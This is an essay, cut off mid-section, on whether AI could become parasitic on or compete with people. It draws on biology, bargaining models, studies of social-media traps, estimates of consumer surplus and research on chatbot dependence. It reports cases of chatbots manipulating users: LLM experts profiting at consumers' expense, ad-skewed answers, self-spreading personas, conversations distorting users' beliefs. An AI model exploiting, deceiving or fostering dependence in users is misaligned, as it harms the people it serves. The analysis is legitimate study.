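# Could AI Become Parasitic on Human Society? Dependence, Extraction and the Risk of a Competitor

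## Parasitism, mutualism and the argument about AI

A parasite is an organism that lives at the expense of another organism, its host. The word comes from the Greek *parasitos*, which *Parasites or Cohabitants* (Vannier-Santos and Lenzi, 2011) defines as a person who eats at somebody else's table. Some biologists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers now argue that artificial intelligence could become parasitic on people. Roughly, they worry that people could become unable to do without AI systems, that the systems or the firms that own them could then take more from people than they give back, and that the systems could later stop needing people and compete with them for the same resources. Other researchers think the relationship is good for people and can stay that way. Both groups take their terms from biology, where those terms have fairly exact meanings.

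### Five terms from biology

Symbiosis is the broadest of the terms. Biologists use it whether or not the organisms benefit, whereas in everyday English a "symbiotic" arrangement suits everybody. The nineteenth-century botanist Heinrich Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as "the living together of unlike organisms", and *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* starts from his definition. In *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum*, Drew, Stevens and King (2021) apply the word to any potentially long-lasting physical association, whatever its effect on either organism. A lichen, for example, is a fungus and an alga living as a single body. Textbooks present it as a partnership, but Vannier-Santos and Lenzi recall that Simon Schwendener, the Swiss botanist who described its dual nature in 1869, considered the fungus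 a parasite and compared it to a spider with its victim.

The other four terms describe the effect on each party, which biologists mark with a plus, a zero or a minus. These signs refer to effects on Darwinian fitness, which *Evolutionary biology and anthropology suggest biome reconstitution as a necessary approach* (Parker and Ollerton, 2013) explains as an organism's ability to reproduce and the number and quality of its offspring.

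- Mutualism (+/+) leaves both parties better off than they would be without each other. A bee gets food from a flower and carries the flower's pollen.
- Commensalism (+/0) benefits one party and makes no difference to the other. Parker and Ollerton give the beef tapeworm, which can live in a person for more than twenty years and which parasitologists regard as harmless.
- Parasitism (+/−) benefits one party and leaves the other worse off than it would be alone. A cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which feed the cuckoo's chick and often lose their own.
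- Competition (−/−) arises when two parties need the same resources and each is worse off for the other's presence, as when an oak and a beech stand close together and take each other's light and water.

The cuckoo is a useful example of a parasite because it does not live inside its host or feed on its body, and it may be much larger than the host.

The effects two species have on each other can change. Parker and Ollerton point out that an insect too small to touch the sexual parts of a flower takes the food without pollinating, so the plant gets nothing in return. Most land plants trade sugars for water and nutrients with fungi in their roots, but when nutrients are already abundant, the fungus takes more from the plant than it supplies, according to *Microsporidian coinfection reduces fitness of a fungal pathogen*. Lewin and Khadempour (2026), in *mGem*, describe the algae that feed corals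 and can turn parasitic when extreme temperatures stress the coral. They also describe how *Bifidobacterium*, a gut bacterium generally considered beneficial, caused disease in some patients although the strains had no obvious disease-causing traits. The cause was largely the patients' own susceptibility, so a relationship can become harmful through a change in the host alone.

Drew and colleagues see growing evidence that microbes can evolve quickly and shift drastically between mutualism and parasitism. Matthews, Mikonranta and Raymond (2019), by contrast, start from the observation that many symbionts have stable, useful relationships with their hosts. In *Shifts along the parasite–mutualist continuum are opposed by fundamental trade-offs*, they argue from work on the gut symbiosis of a moth larva that trade-offs keep these relationships stable. No biological law requires mutualists to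 become parasites or to remain mutualists.

A parasite also does not need to intend anything. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, a study of a virus that infects bacteria, defines a mutualist as a partner that benefits its host more than it harms it, and a parasite as one that does the reverse. A virus has no wishes or plans, so someone can call an AI system parasitic without claiming that it is conscious or malicious, or that it has goals of its own.

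### The no-interaction baseline

Biologists judge whether an interaction helps or harms each party against a no-interaction baseline, which is how well that party would do if the other did not exist. For small organisms, they can measure this baseline by raising some hosts with the symbiont and some without, under the same conditions, and comparing the two groups.

Removing a symbiont from a host that has always had it can show that the host depends on it, but not whether the host ever benefited from it. Some hosts die when they lose the microbes inside their cells, and biologists typically interpret such cases as mutualism. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) explains that in numerous instances the microbe has become part of a core process of the host and created a need the host did not have before, a relationship Sullivan calls addictive.

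Parasitic worms in people show how hard it can be to tell the two readings apart. Parker and Ollerton suggest that human immune systems first tolerated the worms and then evolved to "expect" them, so the worms' disappearance from industrialised countries contributes to allergies and autoimmune disease. They conclude that the relation is mutualistic under at least some conditions. But the same history fits Sullivan's pattern, because an immune system that had never been exposed to worms might have developed well without them.

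The same distinction applies to people and AI. Suppose a firm would earn 100 a year in a world without AI. It adopts an AI system, earns 120, and lets go of the staff who used to do the work by hand. If the firm and the seller stopped cooperating now, the firm would earn only 70, which is called its disagreement point. The system is worth 20 to the firm compared with the baseline of 100, but 50 compared with the disagreement point, which is the comparison the firm faces when the contract comes up for renewal. If the seller then raises the price until the firm is left with 80, the firm will still renew because 80 is more than 70, even though it is worse off than if AI had never existed.

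The baseline is much harder to observe for society as a whole, because nobody can create a second society without AI for comparison. A firm or student who refuses AI does not provide that baseline either, because they still operate in a world with AI, among rivals who use it.

### The AI systems in question

The debate is mostly about large language models (LLMs) and the agents that developers build from them. Developers train an LLM by adjusting billions of numerical weights in a neural network to improve its predictions of the next fragment of text in an enormous body of human writing. Further training, some of it using people's ratings of the answers, produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT. An AI agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with software tools. It can search the web, run a program or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step, which lets it work through long tasks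 with little supervision. A single model can serve thousands of products, so people in very different trades may come to depend on the same few systems.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) lists data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission and social acceptance as things AI systems get from people. Its analogy with relationships between species concerns their structure, meaning whether both sides gain, whether one can shift its burdens onto the other, and whether there is a way out. Chakraborty does not claim that AI is literally another species.

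Taken that way, the analogy is usable, but it needs a measure of gain and loss other than the number of offspring. People stand to lose income, skill, time or political influence to AI, and little of that would show up in a count of offspring. The gain on the other side might be more users, more computing power, more copies of a model, or more revenue for the company that sells it.

### From Butler to the present claims

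The comparison predates the computer. In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper printed a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed Cellarius, a pseudonym of Samuel Butler (The Marginalian, 2022). Butler returned to the theme in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In *The Book of the Machines*, a section of the novel, he asks whether man himself might become "a sort of parasite upon the machines", an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". This reverses the roles in today's argument, because the machines are the host and people live off them. Drew and colleagues list a similar reversal in biology, "inverted parasitism", in which the organism assumed to be the host exploits its smaller partner.

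J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, gave the hopeful version of the argument in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva cannot eat without the tree. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He thought computers could take over that work. People would set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

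Licklider used "symbiosis" for what biologists call mutualism, and he did not expect it to last forever. He was willing to concede that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that by 1980 machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. By his reckoning, that left about fifteen years to use the partnership, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He also noticed that some large automated systems were not partnerships. Their remaining operators did only what engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He thought the name "humanly extended machines" might suit these systems.

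Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, added the idea that a helpful partner can become harmful. His Live Science article, *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, presents his paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* to general readers. Brooks begins with mutualism, in which computers take on some of people's calculation and memory, as writing did before them. He holds that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia because shared knowledge left each person less to remember, and he thinks AI might shrink them further. In his account, smaller heads would make births safer, and people could still do remarkable things, but only as long as they had access to the AI.

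Brooks adds that mutualists can evolve into parasites. Social media platforms began as a way to keep in touch, then captured so much attention that many users no longer had time for sleep or for each other. AI that was even better at holding attention could affect who lives and who has children, and people might eventually evolve more resistance to it. Brooks warns that this forecast about evolution rests on a forecast about technology, and that he may well be wrong. Any genetic change would also take many generations. Later arguments about AI can instead use his account of how technology captures attention, which requires no genetic change.

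Since 2025 the claims have become more direct. Brooks and the philosopher Rachael Brown argued that smartphones can be parasites on their owners. Online observers used the same word for "Spiral Personas", characters that chatbots took on in long conversations and that users then helped to spread. Mohseni's bargaining model covers a later stage, when a partner that no longer needs people becomes a rival.

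Chakraborty's paper proposes "conditional mutualism under governance". It scores coexistence as J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC, where S stands for safety, U for usefulness to both sides, R for reversibility, D for room to develop and C for conflict, and the Greek letters are weights. In simulations, well-governed mutualism scored highly, with almost no domination by either side. Too little governance, or too much, could lead to domination, lock-in with weak benefits, or stunted development. However, the equations include governance as a stabilising term from the start, so the simulations illustrate the thesis more than they test it.

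### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the whole route from dependence to rivalry step by step. The version here is a reconstruction, which separates claims that a reader might accept or reject one at a time:

1. Giving up AI comes to cost people more than keeping it.
2. Whoever gains from the AI can then take more from people than it returns.
3. People do not notice, or they notice and cannot respond.
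4. People end below their no-interaction baseline.
5. AI comes to need people less, and competes with them for resources.

Premises 1 to 4 yield a parasite. Premise 5 yields a competitor.

The first premise is harmless on its own. A fig tree depends on its wasp, but the wasp does not exploit it. Dependence matters because it can leave the disagreement point, *d*, below the baseline, *b*. Let *w* be how well people are actually doing. People who see their situation clearly will stay with the AI as long as *w* is greater than *d*, but they are hosts to a parasite if *w* is less than *b*. Both can be true only if *d* is less than *b*, as it was for the firm, where *d* was 70 and *b* was 100.

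Premise 2 asserts that somebody is also in a position to use the gap. The seller in the example could not push the firm down to 80 if a rival offered an equally good system at a lower price and the firm could switch easily. An AI company gains much power over a customer only when the customer depends on that particular company, not just on AI in general.

Premise 3 covers two different failures. In the first, people know that they are losing, but leaving on their own is too hard, and neither the law nor the market does anything about it. In the second, they are deceived or mistaken, because the loss is slow or because no one can see the baseline. Premise 1 hardly matters in the second case, since a person who wrongly believes that a system helps will keep it even if leaving is easy. These are separate arguments, and the first needs evidence that leaving is hard, while the second needs evidence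 that people misjudge what the system does to them. Hosts can also retaliate, which counts against both arguments. Parker and Ollerton mention models in which a host withdraws resources from a partner that cheats, and people can cancel a subscription, change supplier or pass a law.

Loose accusations of parasitism tend to fail at premise 4. Suppose the seller takes 19 of the 20 that the firm gained. The firm may fairly complain about the split, but it is left with 101, which is still more than it would have had without AI, so the seller is a mutualist, even if a greedy one. Premise 4 also has to hold over the whole period and across everything people value, since a system that takes more than it returns this year may have returned a great deal in the ten years before.

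The last premise, premise 5, does not depend on the other four. An AI that had served people well could go straight from mutualist to competitor once it no longer needed them, and a parasitic AI could go on needing its host indefinitely. Premise 5 is also in tension with the rest of the argument. A parasite lives on what its host produces, so unlike a competitor, it loses something when the host fails. If AI systems learned to run without human labour, the parasitism might end, and people could be in more danger than before.

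## Who would be the parasite, and worse off than what

The claim that AI is parasitic on people is neither true nor false until someone specifies who gains, who loses, and what the loser's position should be compared with.

Whether AI harms online freelancers depends on who counts as the host and what they are compared with. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh and found that most of them used generative AI, and that most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Clients have the same tools, so the time a job takes with AI becomes the basis for its price. The interviews recorded expectations, not incomes, but if the freelancers are right, each of them is better off using AI than refusing it while rivals use it, and worse off than if nobody had it. AI would then have harmed the host if the host is the freelancers as a group,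 but if it is everyone who buys or sells the work, the clients' savings may outweigh the freelancers' losses. Because those savings go to the clients rather than the company that sells the AI, it isn't obvious that the company would be the parasite.

The baseline also has to be defined carefully. Earlier work on bargaining between people and AI compared peace with war, whereas Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI. Over a few years, "before AI" and "without AI" are nearly the same, but over decades they diverge because wages, medicine and schooling would have changed anyway. Someone who is slightly richer in 2040 than in 2020 may still be poorer than she would have been in 2040 without AI. The no-interaction baseline is that 2040 without AI, which can't be observed.

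### Four candidates for the parasite

An AI model does not gain from use in the way a tapeworm gains from a meal. Its copies, users and computing power can serve as a proxy for gain, but they depend on the developer, who can retire a model with millions of users because a newer one is cheaper to run. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) treats the machine itself as the possible parasite. It models one person, one machine and one environment, and proposes to judge the relationship by the flow of information between them. For instance, an LLM that helps a driver depends on the driver to report what is happening on the road. This measure could show who relies on whom at a given moment, but not who gains, since a patient may tell a doctor a great deal and come away better off.

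**The persona.** A persona could gain by appearing in more conversations, much as a meme does when people repeat it. Of the four candidates, it fits the biological pattern most closely because its gain is separate from anyone's revenue. It could spread even if no company profited and the company running the model was trying to get rid of it.

**The company.** A company gains money, data and attention, all of which are measurable. It can make large profits and still be a mutualist, like the greedy seller who left the firm with 101.

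**The whole sector**, which includes developers, chip makers, data centre owners and their investors, gains revenue, electricity and skilled labour from the rest of the economy. People can depend on the sector more than on any single company, because a customer who can easily switch chatbots may still be unable to do without them. Competition would then protect her from high prices but not from a harm common to all chatbots.

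### Brown and Brooks on smartphones

The most developed argument of this kind is about phones, in Brown and Brooks's "Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?" (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2025). Some philosophers regard a phone as an extension of its owner's mind, like a notebook used in place of memory. But unlike a notebook, a phone has a supplier who can change what it does, and its behaviour reflects the "goals and desires of the companies that produced it" (Brown and Brooks, quoted in Downes 2025).

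In Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks describe for general readers how smartphones turned from mutualists into parasites on people's attention, much as Brooks says social media did. As phones became nearly indispensable, some of the most popular apps came to serve app makers and advertisers better than they serve users. These apps keep people scrolling and angry, and companies use data from the scrolling to hold their attention even better. Brown and Brooks add mood disorders to the lost sleep and neglected friendships that Brooks describes.

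Brown and Brooks base their idea of a way back to mutualism on the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish. When a wrasse cheats by biting one of these fish, its client may chase it or stop visiting, which biologists call policing. To police a partner, a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it, typically by withdrawing what the partner wants. Brown and Brooks think phone users struggle to do either. Companies do not announce which features they designed to keep people hooked, and a user who does notice still needs the phone for banking, government services and things she no longer remembers unaided. Brown and Brooks therefore look to collective measures, such as Australia's ban on social media for children and limits on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

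The argument is weakest where it moves from "serves its maker" to "parasite". The Open Forum article defines a parasite as a species that benefits while its host "bears a cost", but a flower also bears a cost when it makes nectar for bees, which are mutualists. Likewise, an app could serve its maker's interests more than its user's and still leave the user above her baseline. Brown and Brooks say that users and phones resemble hosts and parasites "at least some of the time", which is easier to defend. A phone carries a map and a glucose monitor as well as a social media feed, so the charge of parasitism makes more sense against particular apps than against the device.

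Their two conditions carry over well to AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* provides some early evidence on the capacity to respond. It describes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, 42 per cent of whom deliberately limited their use of AI, largely over privacy and security. People can evidently hold back from a harm they suspect, but the survey does not show whether they could give AI up or would notice a harm that nobody had warned them about. Brown told ANU Reporter that it is really hard to know whether generative AI tools make people dumber or free their minds for other tasks.

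### Are companies the real parasites?

One might object that "parasite" is a fancy name for an ordinary business practice. Phones have no desires and earn no money. If an app keeps someone awake until two in the morning, people at a company designed it to do so and the company collects the advertising money, so calling the phone a parasite shifts blame away from them. Brown comes close to agreeing in her ANU Reporter interview, where she locates the problem in the relationship between users and the companies competing for their attention. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* reaches a similar view from the idea of the extended mind. If a phone is part of its user's mind, then she pays every month for part of her own mind and is shown advertisements there, so it matters a great deal who controls the device.

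If the objection is right, the harm an AI system does should depend on who sets its goals and under what rules. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran experiments on markets in which the seller is an expert who knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a car mechanic does. LLMs acting as the experts earned substantially more than human experts, at the consumers' expense. When human experts were allowed to delegate to an LLM, most did, especially if they could choose its objective, and a large share of them then put efficiency ahead of pure self-interest. These mixed markets did better than markets with only human experts under transparency rules, but the advantage disappeared with obfuscation.

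So the same technology helped or hurt consumers depending on what people told it to do and how openly they did it, much as the objection predicts. But the experiments were one-shot, so the experts, unlike a real company, had no reputation to protect.

The objection is mostly right about current commercial products. The company is a better candidate for the parasite than the app, which is the means by which the company exploits users. But exploitation by companies does not cover every case. A persona may spread without making anyone money, and then calling it a parasite does not hide an exploiter. Users can also harm each other through a product, even if nobody at the company planned it.

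### When each user gains and the group loses

Whether a product harms its host can depend on whether the host is a single user or all users together. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) models people who contribute to a joint project and share the result. Even a tiny improvement from AI in each person's contribution can lead everyone to stop making an effort, which leaves the project much worse than it would be under a ban on AI. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model a slower route to the same outcome. Each person gains by using AI, but its output enters the training data of later models and makes them worse for everybody. Both papers show that this pattern is possible but do not measure how common it is.

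*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. The researchers first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To make it in students' interest to answer honestly, they explained that a computer would later draw a random offer, which participants would receive only if their answers implied they would accept it. They then asked how much a student would need if the other participating students at her university were also asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students, including her, to deactivate together.

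Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for four weeks:

| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user, with others receiving the same request | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students (current users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participating students (non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

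The average TikTok user needs $55 to leave on her own but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. If a campus without TikTok is the baseline, set at $0, her present position is −$24, and leaving on her own would lower it by $55, to −$79. She stays because leaving on her own would be worse, even though she would be better off if nobody used TikTok. Parasitism on a clear-sighted host requires this order, with the disagreement point lowest, the present position in the middle and the baseline highest.

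People can be caught in the trap without being mistaken or addicted. Users most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying, and each additional user makes staying away a little worse for everyone else. A company can profit from this because, as the 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* points out, a producer can raise demand by making life worse for non-users instead of improving the product. Its example is the green bubble that some teenagers dread, which marks text messages from people without an iPhone.

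Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about map apps, to check that their questions were not just bringing out a general dislike of technology. Only 5 per cent of respondents preferred a world without map apps, which is reassuring. But the two TikTok results differ widely. In the priced choice, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, while only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Some of them may have wanted a four-week break with their friends more than a world without TikTok. The Instagram average of $6 is also small, and students at American colleges are not typical of all users. But even a mass deactivation would have left many accounts open, so Bursztyn and colleagues think their method understates the harm.

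### Has anyone found such a trap for AI?

In the closest study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The two main experiments included 1,992 parents. Each parent gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than 60 per cent higher at 80 per cent use than at 20 per cent.

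Some parents, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI freely later did nearly 20 per cent worse on a reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, but they offered almost the same amount for the subscription as the other parents. Fifty-seven per cent of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents. They thought AI was bad for children but still wanted it for their own child as long as other children had it.

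Bursztyn and colleagues ran further experiments to test another explanation, that parents took widespread use as a sign of quality. News of higher use did not significantly change parents' opinion of the product or their support for a ban. When asked why they let their own child use AI, about 20 per cent of parents who favoured a ban mentioned the fear of falling behind, the most common kind of reason.

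This is good evidence of competitive pressure, but it does not establish a trap. The parents put a price on the subscription but gave only a yes or no answer about a world without AI in schools, so there are no two sums to compare, as there were with TikTok. Most parents who had not read the warning did not want a ban. The teenagers, whose skills are at stake, did not take part.

Opinion polls have also asked about AI in general. According to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, YouGov found that 42 per cent of British adults, and 55 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. This resembles the social media result, since the young are probably among the heaviest users. But poll respondents don't have to give anything up, and they may be thinking of fake videos or their job prospects rather than their own chatbots. A proper test, which none of these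 studies ran, would pay people to give up AI alone, and then ask what they would pay, or demand, for their whole class or profession to give it up.

### What users gain from generative AI

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, meaning value beyond what they paid for it, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for the main sellers. The estimate appeared in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). As Collis presents it, the calculation multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for twelve months.

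The $98 is the average amount a user would need to give up AI for a month. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offer each respondent one random amount between $1 and $500 to go a month without any AI tools, then draw a demand curve from the share who refuse at each price. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average rose from $98 to $124.50 and the national total from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. The latest national total, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

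A small group accounts for much of the total. In March 2026, half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for about $11 or less, while 12 per cent refused even $500. Most users are therefore not yet very dependent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who use one tool and people who use several. They read the second result as a possible sign that the average user could easily replace one tool with another, which would leave any single company with little to exploit.

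The estimates support mutualism, but less strongly than they appear to, because they rest on the same question that produced the $55 figure for TikTok. A respondent imagines a month without AI while her colleagues and classmates keep theirs, so her answer compares having AI with her disagreement point, not her baseline. By this measure, TikTok also makes its users better off. A loss of skill would also raise the estimate, because someone who can no longer write a report unaided will demand more money to go without the tool.

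Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate is not a full welfare analysis. It leaves out producers' gains, "digital addiction", the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Some omissions make the total too low. The researchers count nobody's valuation above $500, and losing AI for a year might hurt a user more than losing it for twelve separate months. The offers were hypothetical, unlike those in the TikTok experiment.

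The figure is probably more misleading for some uses than for others. Looking up a fact with a chatbot has little effect on anyone else, and 83 per cent of the users in the March survey sought information this way. For such uses, the estimate may be close to the true gain. It is least reliable where people compete, as in school and at work, and almost half of the respondents used AI for work.

### Four cases

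A **calculator** creates dependence without parasitism. Many people who own one can no longer do long division, and they would struggle if all calculators vanished. But the maker got its few dollars at the sale and cannot charge more later or change what the buttons do. Many rivals sell the same thing. Unless the lost skill was worth more to the owner than years of quick, correct arithmetic, she is above her baseline, and she and the maker are mutualists.

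An **advertising-funded chatbot** could be mutualistic or parasitic. The company and its advertisers gain, and the user gets answers without paying. The relationship is mutualistic as long as the answers are worth more to her than the attention and data she gives up. But if the company lets advertisers influence the answers, she might buy the wrong mattress or insurance and lose more than the chatbot ever saved her, without finding out. Users do object to advertisements they can see. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, 91 per cent of the reviews about advertisements were negative, most of them concerning Microsoft Copilot. Reviewers are a self-selected group, though, and people who notice and dislike the advertising may still be better off with the chatbot than without it.

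Most taxpayers in a tolerably run state are better off than they would be if nobody paid tax and nobody built the roads. They would prefer to get the same roads, courts and hospitals for nothing, but that is not an available baseline. A ruler who collects the same tax and spends it on palaces is a parasite on those taxpayers. Judged only by how hard it is to leave, a tax looks worse than any chatbot, because it is compulsory and moving abroad to avoid it is expensive. For an individual who pays in far more than she receives, the answer may differ from the answer for the country.

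A **drug that treats the dependence it caused** is the clearest parasite of the four, and its seller is the party that gains. Each dose leaves the patient better off than she would be in withdrawal, so she will pay well for it, but she is worse off than if she had never started. If the drug also controls an illness she already had, the baseline is that illness untreated, and she may be better off with the drug. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains its survey method by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give up coffee for a month. Part of a heavy coffee drinker's price would be compensation for the withdrawal headache, which the survey would count as a benefit of coffee.

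## Dependence: when people can no longer do without a system

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe most evenings uses it. If she stops planning meals because she counts on the chatbot to do it, she relies on it, though she could easily go back to her cookbooks. She depends on it once going back is hard, perhaps because she has given the books away or can no longer cook without instructions. So someone who uses AI all day may depend on it less than someone who uses it once a week, if he could stop more easily.

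The exit cost is what a person or institution loses by giving a system up. In the notation of the five premises, it is the present position *w* minus the disagreement point *d*, and it has two parts:

*w* − *d* = (*w* − *b*) + (*b* − *d*)

For the firm that let its staff go, the exit cost is 50. Of that, 20 is the benefit of AI, which the firm would lose even if it had kept everyone, and the other 30 comes from dependence. A high exit cost can mean that a system is very good, that the alternatives have disappeared, or both. The duration of the loss also matters, since a firm that can rehire within a month loses less than one whose trade nobody practises any more.

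Dependence can be almost total without any parasitism, as with the fig tree and its wasp. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and neither partner could now do without the other. Eight billion people could not feed themselves by hunting and gathering if farming stopped. In both cases *d* is disastrously low, but this does not make *w* lower than *b*. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, count a navigator who gains GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars as deskilled but not disempowered. In their view, a lost skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values.

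Dependence still matters because it lowers *d*, which lets a supplier charge more. Even if the supplier is honest, every breakdown does more damage when people have lost skills. And *d* can fall for years without anyone noticing, because people only find out what they can do unaided when they have to.

### A feedback loop in two simulations

Reliance on a machine could turn into dependence by itself if people who stop practising a task find it harder and so use the machine more often. Jiejun Hu-Bolz and James Stovold have built two models around this idea. The first, in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, starts with a person who can investigate a question herself, which takes effort, or ask a machine, which is easy but less likely to produce a good answer. As she asks the machine more, she gets worse at investigating, so investigating takes more effort and she asks again. Meanwhile,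 the machine adapts to her and its guesses seem more plausible, but she can check them only by investigating for herself, which she does less and less.

The paper describes this loop, but its equations don't make direct investigation progressively harder. In the simulation, the person knows the task well or badly and learns by trial and error which kind of prompt brings the most reward. With a higher reward for knowledge, she quickly settled on one strategy and stopped exploring, which the paper treats as a warning that early satisfaction can cut learning short. The run it calls parasitic used other settings, under which information flowed from the person to the machine and almost none came back. This exchange was lopsided, but the person had not become dependent on the machine, since it barely influenced her.

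*Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026) includes a cost barrier in its equations. It measures a person's knowledge *s* from 0 to 1 and multiplies the cost of effort by e^(−κ*s*), where κ sets how much knowledge lowers that cost. If κ is 1, the cost is about 2.7 times as high for someone who knows nothing as for someone who knows everything. In the model, people with little knowledge therefore investigate little and learn little.

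The 2026 model has four groups: expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. Only people can observe the environment, so the machines have to learn about it from them. To produce a parasitic scenario, Hu-Bolz and Stovold strengthened the machines' influence on casual users, reduced what those users learn from experts, and made their information noisier. The casual users' knowledge rose from almost zero to about 0.85. They worked hard at first, then stopped making any effort. They still finished with less uncertainty about the environment than in the mutualistic scenario, so to an observer they would appear to have learned successfully.

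Hu-Bolz and Stovold regard it as a masquerade, because the pull of the machines had produced the knowledge. To expose it, they reran the model with the links between people and machines cut. Comparing the two runs, they found that the machines drew much more from people under the parasitic settings.

However, the casual users in the model ended up better informed, because effort moves people's beliefs towards the truth whatever prompted it. The equations therefore do not show that these users were worse off. Nor is the model a test of dependence, which would require taking the machines away at the end to see how the users manage.

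The model can also settle into different outcomes under the same settings, depending on how much people know at the start. Casual users who began with plenty of knowledge kept it at every level of noise. Those who began with very little stayed ignorant until the noise reached a threshold, at which some of them drifted into a middling range where effort was less of a burden, and the group's knowledge jumped. The paper treats this tipping point partly as the collapse of the mutualistic outcome and partly as a possible way out of the trap, so it is unclear whether reaching it would be good or bad for a real society.

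Both papers report simulations whose parameters the two researchers chose. The first says that its model is not yet calibrated with real data, and the second says that it is an open question whether extraction can emerge without someone building it in. The simulations show that the loop is coherent, but measuring its strength requires evidence from real people.

### How many users say they cannot cope

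Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest. On the scale for reliance and dependency, "mild" covers habitual checking or discomfort without the AI, "moderate" means difficulty functioning without it, and "severe" means the user cannot function without it.

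Severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and mild reliance in about 1 in 150, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Severe emotional attachment was about twice as common as severe reliance. The most dependent users consulted Claude before almost every action, asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running into message limits. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other support had collapsed. Some of them may have been doing very badly without AI, so they could be both highly dependent on it and better off with it.

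The study's main measure is "disempowerment potential", the chance that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development. It was more common where users relied more on the AI, although that does not show which caused the other.

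Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations favorably. This is some evidence for premise 3, at least for beliefs, since a person who believes something false may never discover the loss.

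In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude, its users, or the kind of person who gives ratings had changed. They also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

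These figures count conversations, and one anxious person may start dozens in a week, so they cannot be read as shares of the population. They also come from one company's product. The raters were AI models, whose ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95 per cent of the time, which is a generous standard on a four-level severity scale. For dependence, the larger gap is that the first step excluded purely technical conversations. A programmer who can no longer program without Claude would hardly appear in the results. She may not know she is dependent, so researchers have to take the tool away to find this out.

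### Doctors who look for polyps

Colonoscopy is well suited to such a test. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

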